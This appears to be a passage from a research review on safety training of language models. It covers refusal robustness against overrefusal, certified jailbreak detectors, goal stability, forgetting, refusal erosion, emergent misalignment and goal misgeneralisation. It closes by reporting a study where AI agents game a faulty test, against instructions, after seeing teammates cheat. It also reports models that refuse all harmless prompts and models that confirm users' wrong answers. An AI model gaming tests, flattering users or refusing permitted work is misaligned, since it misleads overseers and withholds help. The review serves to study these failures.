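The safe prompts in the fourth column resemble harmful ones. The last column comes from a separate set of 60 ordinary requests. At step 50 the model resisted every attack because it was useless. It refused all the safe prompts and gave no helpful answers. It became easier to attack as it became more useful, but the fixed attacks missed most of this change. At step 250 the model looked about twelve times safer under the fixed attacks than under the regenerated ones.

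Lan and colleagues could return attack success to zero at step 500 by removing a few directions from the model's internal activity, but refusals of safe prompts then rose to 96.8% and clearly helpful answers fell to 3.3%. The study covers one model and one random seed, so a better compromise may be possible in other models. Even so, the result shows why refusal measurements are of little use without matching measurements on harmless requests.

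### What the guarantee attaches to

Smoothed detectors and erase-and-check both guarantee a detector's decision to flag a harmful request, whether or not the attack is fragile. With smoothing, the decision holds after about two token replacements in a short prompt, and with erase-and-check it holds after a limited number of added tokens. If the system always refuses flagged requests, the refusal has the same guarantee. These guarantees come from the procedure around the model. Training can enlarge the smoothing radius by making the detector more reliable on noisy copies, but the adversarial training methods described above, with or without a KL penalty, do not certify the language model's own refusals.

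Neither proof depends on the language model's weights, so both certificates still hold after that model is fine-tuned, as long as the detector stays the same. If a smoothed detector changes, its owner can measure $p$ again and compute a new radius. There is no comparable bound on how many harmless requests the detector will flag.

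## Whether a model's goals survive further training and new situations

A tester can check whether a model refuses harmful requests by sending one and reading the answer. A goal is harder to test because it shows only in the model's choices, and many goals can lead to the same choice. The tester has to specify beforehand the intended goal, the situations to examine, and the further training the model will go through.

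Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, provide a usable measure. They write a goal as a reward function $R$ and a situation, which they call a level, as $\theta$. A policy's regret is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V^R$ is the expected total reward. We can then call a model's goal stable, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if its regret under the intended goal stays below $\varepsilon$ in every listed situation and after every listed kind of training. This definition concerns behaviour, not the model's descriptions of itself, such as the answers to personality questions that a KL penalty kept from drifting in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues.

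Regret also rises if a model becomes incompetent. To tell incompetence from pursuit of a different goal, one can score the same behaviour under a second goal. Suppose a mouse is meant to find the cheese in a maze. If it runs straight to the top left corner, where the cheese used to be, it does badly at "reach the cheese" and perfectly at "reach the corner", while a lost mouse does badly at both.

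Later training can change a model's goal. Even with no change to the weights, a new situation can reveal that the model never learned the intended goal. A penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version may help prevent later training from changing the goal, but it also preserves a goal that was wrong from the start.

### Staying close without a penalty

Some training methods may keep a model close to its starting point even when the training objective doesn't require it. According to *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions to a new task that have a small KL divergence from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such tendency, because it trains the model to imitate answers that may be very unlike its own.

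Suppose a model answers a question in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and only the first two answers are right. Sampling from the model and keeping only the right answers gives the distribution $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$. Its divergence from the original model, $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. SFT on only the second answer leads to $(0,1,0)$, which is also always right but has a divergence of 2.30.

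The theorem in *RL's Razor* extends this to repeated training. It covers a single decision with finitely many answers and a reward of 0 or 1. Each training round reweights the current policy towards correct answers and then fits the closest policy the model can represent. If the representable policies form a suitable family and the fit is exact, the policy converges to the always-correct one with the smallest divergence from the starting policy.

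Ordinary policy gradient training doesn't complete the fit in each round, so it gives a different result. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, converted to probabilities by a softmax, the gradient raises the score of each right answer in proportion to its current probability. The score of the more likely right answer therefore rises faster. With very small steps, the policy gives the first answer about 96% of the time and the second about 3% by the time its accuracy reaches 99%. It tends towards always giving the first answer, which has a divergence of 0.92. This is above the minimum of 0.69 but far below 2.30.

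The appendix also claims that inexact fits converge to the same limit if the errors have a finite sum. That can't be right as stated, because if the first round lands on $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, later exact rounds leave the policy there. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the condition on the family of policies. The theory makes it plausible that on-policy training stays fairly close to the original model, but not that it finds the closest solution.

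The experimental evidence is stronger. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and the robot policy OpenVLA 7B on picking up a can. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL term. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged, while SFT increasingly degraded them.

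To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a toy task on which they could train networks to convergence hundreds of times. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and to respond to a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothes. A curve based on the divergence $D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. For the language models, the fit based on divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

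(The best predictor reverses the divergence in the theorem. In the toy task this hardly matters, because the theorem's version reaches 0.93.)

In the most telling test, Shenfeld and colleagues drew SFT labels from what the paper calls an oracle. For each digit, they calculated which distribution was closest to the original network's among those that give only correct labels. A network trained on these labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. So in the toy task at least, the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the distribution it learns, and SFT can have the same advantage with the right labels.

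### Is closeness the cause?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap between the methods but explain it differently. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on three tasks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| New task | SFT: gain / change elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain / change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
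| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, without GRPO's comparison between answers in a group, also forgot little. The on-policy data is therefore the likely reason for the low forgetting.

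In their account, the model is treated as a mixture of two humps of probability, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one near the new task. SFT penalises the model for missing any of the supplied answers, so it first stretches the new hump and then takes probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning shifts the new hump and leaves the old one mostly alone. In a simulation, SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old hump, and reinforcement learning lost almost none. But when the model began with only one hump, reinforcement learning lost more than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). It also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

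In this study, divergence from the original model predicted forgetting less well. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing elsewhere. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen that learned general knowledge from its own filtered answers had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14 points.

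That last method resembles the oracle. It samples five answers per question from the original model, keeps the right ones and trains on them. In the three-answer example, this produces data from $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, the closest always-right policy. Yet Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting, and the small Llama model ended at a divergence of 39.3 on general knowledge, compared with 4.1 for reinforcement learning. Training didn't reach the nearby target policy. Collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

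The size of the training steps may explain part of this. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of these comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, one of these SFT runs gained 1.03 points less on the new task than the best-scoring run, but retained 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In the general-knowledge setting of Chen and colleagues, a retuned SFT run matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

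Joshi and colleagues also show that an on-policy form of SFT can lose a lot of retention for a small gain on the new task if the user chooses its settings only by performance on that task. On-policy training is therefore less sensitive to poor settings, but it doesn't guarantee retention, and careful off-policy training can do about as well.

### What happens to refusals

The language benchmarks in *RL's Razor* test common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming, but not refusal or goals. The other two studies include jailbreaks and harmful requests, but their headline figures average these with mathematics and general knowledge, so refusals could fall without a noticeable change in those figures.

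The predictor in *RL's Razor* averages the divergence only over prompts from the new task, so a low value does not guarantee that behaviour on other prompts is unchanged. If the new task is answering chemistry questions, a model could answer every one exactly as before, with a divergence of zero, and still comply with every harmful request. Any link between the two behaviours has to come from how the network shares its weights across prompts, and no theorem here describes that.

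*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* makes the gap easy to see. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, with a KL penalty. The exact best policy again multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{g/\tau}$, where $g$ is the success rate. For a safety score $s$, the average therefore changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,\,e^{g/\tau})}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{g/\tau}]}.$$

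The paper's theorem bounds the drift in safety by a covariance between safety and success, so there is no drift if the two are independent. For example, an arithmetic reward is zero for every answer to a harmful request, so the exact best policy refuses those requests just as often as before training.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, define refusal erosion as the refusal rate before a training stage minus the rate after it. They copied a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques. After identical supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the two copies differed by about one point in refusal, general ability and instruction following.

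The next stage was reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the safety-text copy lost far less of its refusal than the web-text copy. Under DPO, the web-text copy lost 32.2 points and the safety-text copy lost 24.0.

On-policy training with an explicit KL penalty, on a task unrelated to harm, still eroded refusals. The amount of erosion also depended on something the tests before training had missed. Lu and colleagues found that the safety text protects only if it comes last in pretraining, and that its effect nearly vanishes when that final window is a very small part of the whole, as 500 million tokens would be for most current models. Erosion may vary for other reasons in larger models, but this experiment doesn't identify them.

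A developer can also prepare a model for later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the original safety training so that the safety reward stays flat as later fine-tuning moves the model away from its starting point. The idea is the same as for flat minima, except that distance is measured in outputs instead of weights. On Mistral and Qwen models fine-tuned on general instructions, the method preserved the safety reward best at moderate strength as the KL divergence grew. These measurements cover particular kinds of fine-tuning and don't provide a bound that holds for all of them.

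### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Implicit regularisation matters here because at least two solutions would fit the medical data. The model could give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become harmful in general. The loss does not distinguish between these solutions, so the training procedure's implicit bias determines which one the model learns.

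Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow solution by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and data. None produced a model with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the preference for the broad solution isn't an accident of one schedule, although a search over schedules can't rule out a good narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity before the harmful training to predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on what the model already contains.

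If training tends to produce the wrong solution, a penalty might change that. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the damage to medicine, using about 300 examples of good behaviour on other subjects. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The best trade-offs came from DPO and from a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on the 300 prompts. Azarbal and colleagues report that separate work on the same medical data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing.

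The same examples can have such different effects probably because the two methods take different amounts of information from them. Imitation uses one written answer per prompt, which the model can memorise. A KL penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it also penalises changes in what the model might have written.

The other experiment is closer to ordinary training because its data contain no bad behaviour. The model Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which users sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the assistant in the examples always agreed. Gemma 2B became better at mathematics but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including about capital cities and medicine, even when it answered correctly if asked directly.

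Azarbal and colleagues tried to prevent this with examples in which the assistant corrects a user about capital cities. A KL penalty on those examples looked promising, and removing the part of each update that conflicted with them gave the best single result, but the uncertainty was large with six training runs per method. The protection was also mostly limited to the subject of the examples. Only corrections about common divisors prevented false agreement about common divisors. Even a well-placed penalty therefore protects a limited range of behaviour, and nobody can yet calculate that range.

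Some researchers doubt that the measurements of emergent misalignment are reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length in the training data largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement about mixing in harmless data to the length of the test questions. Azarbal and colleagues used the standard questions, so their ranking of methods is more trustworthy than their absolute rates. Sensitivity to question length is a serious problem for a definition of goal stability that depends on a list of situations, because lengthening a question is a very small change of situation.

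### When the learned goal was never the intended one

The mouse that runs to the corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. During training the cheese is nearly always in the corner, so seeking the cheese and seeking the corner lead to the same behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the wrong goal does badly on the right one. If a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, and rewards are scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner falls short of the best average reward by at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha=0.01$ and training only gets within 0.01 of the best average reward, it may produce this mouse. If every level after training is distinguishing and the mouse loses more than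 0.5 on each, its average shortfall rises from at most 0.01 to more than 0.5. The paper's first theorem generalises this example, showing that the failure is possible but not that training will produce it.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary who chooses the levels with the highest regret:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G^R(\pi;\theta)\big],$$

where $\Lambda$ is any distribution over levels. This is a robust objective with a stated uncertainty set, solved directly instead of through a penalty. The second theorem says that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution of levels.

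This follows because the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ averaged over any distribution of levels.

It matters that the adversary maximises regret instead of minimising reward. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every mouse gets zero reward there. The worst-case reward is then zero for every mouse, so training does not favour the one that looks for cheese. The regret in that maze is also zero, so a regret-maximising adversary picks a maze in which a better mouse would have succeeded.

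The theorem requires that the adversary can find or create distinguishing levels before the model is in use, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. The second condition is harder to meet for language models, because a learned reward is least reliable on answers unlike the ones people compared to train it.

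Experiments tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In one, cheese is usually in the corner, and in another, it usually lies on a dish. In the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The training levels have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key makes sense, but the test levels have more keys than chests.

Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner world at 1%, and some succeeded at lower percentages. The strongest combination, an adversary that edits levels and is given the best possible score for each, worked in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

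Computing the best possible score required an algorithm that solves each maze exactly. Without it, the adversary has to estimate regret from the best result the agent has achieved so far. In the key world, the agent rarely scored well by chance on distinguishing levels, so the adversary underestimated their regret and seldom chose them. As a result, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. If training contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary can help only if its edits can create them. An adversary for language models would have to work without an equivalent of the maze solver, and it would need a way to generate situations in which two goals lead to different behaviour.

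### The same weights in different company

Some new situations involve other models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

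Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The weights never changed in these experiments, so the KL divergence from the original model was zero on every prompt and any limit on weight changes was trivially met. The record of a teammate's accepted cheat changed the input by far more than a few tokens, and it wasn't a rewording of the same request. None of the uncertainty sets used for prompts, weights or rewards contains such a record. Regret training could include such records as levels, but only if someone had already thought of them.

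It is less clear that the agents' goals changed. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and some agents cited this in their written reasoning. It also supplies working code, and many agents copied cheats marked as rejected in the record. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Permission also had an effect without an example to copy, as 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among team agents who had an empty record and did not get that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

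The effect only partly lasted. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

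Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 3.5% in the same setting.
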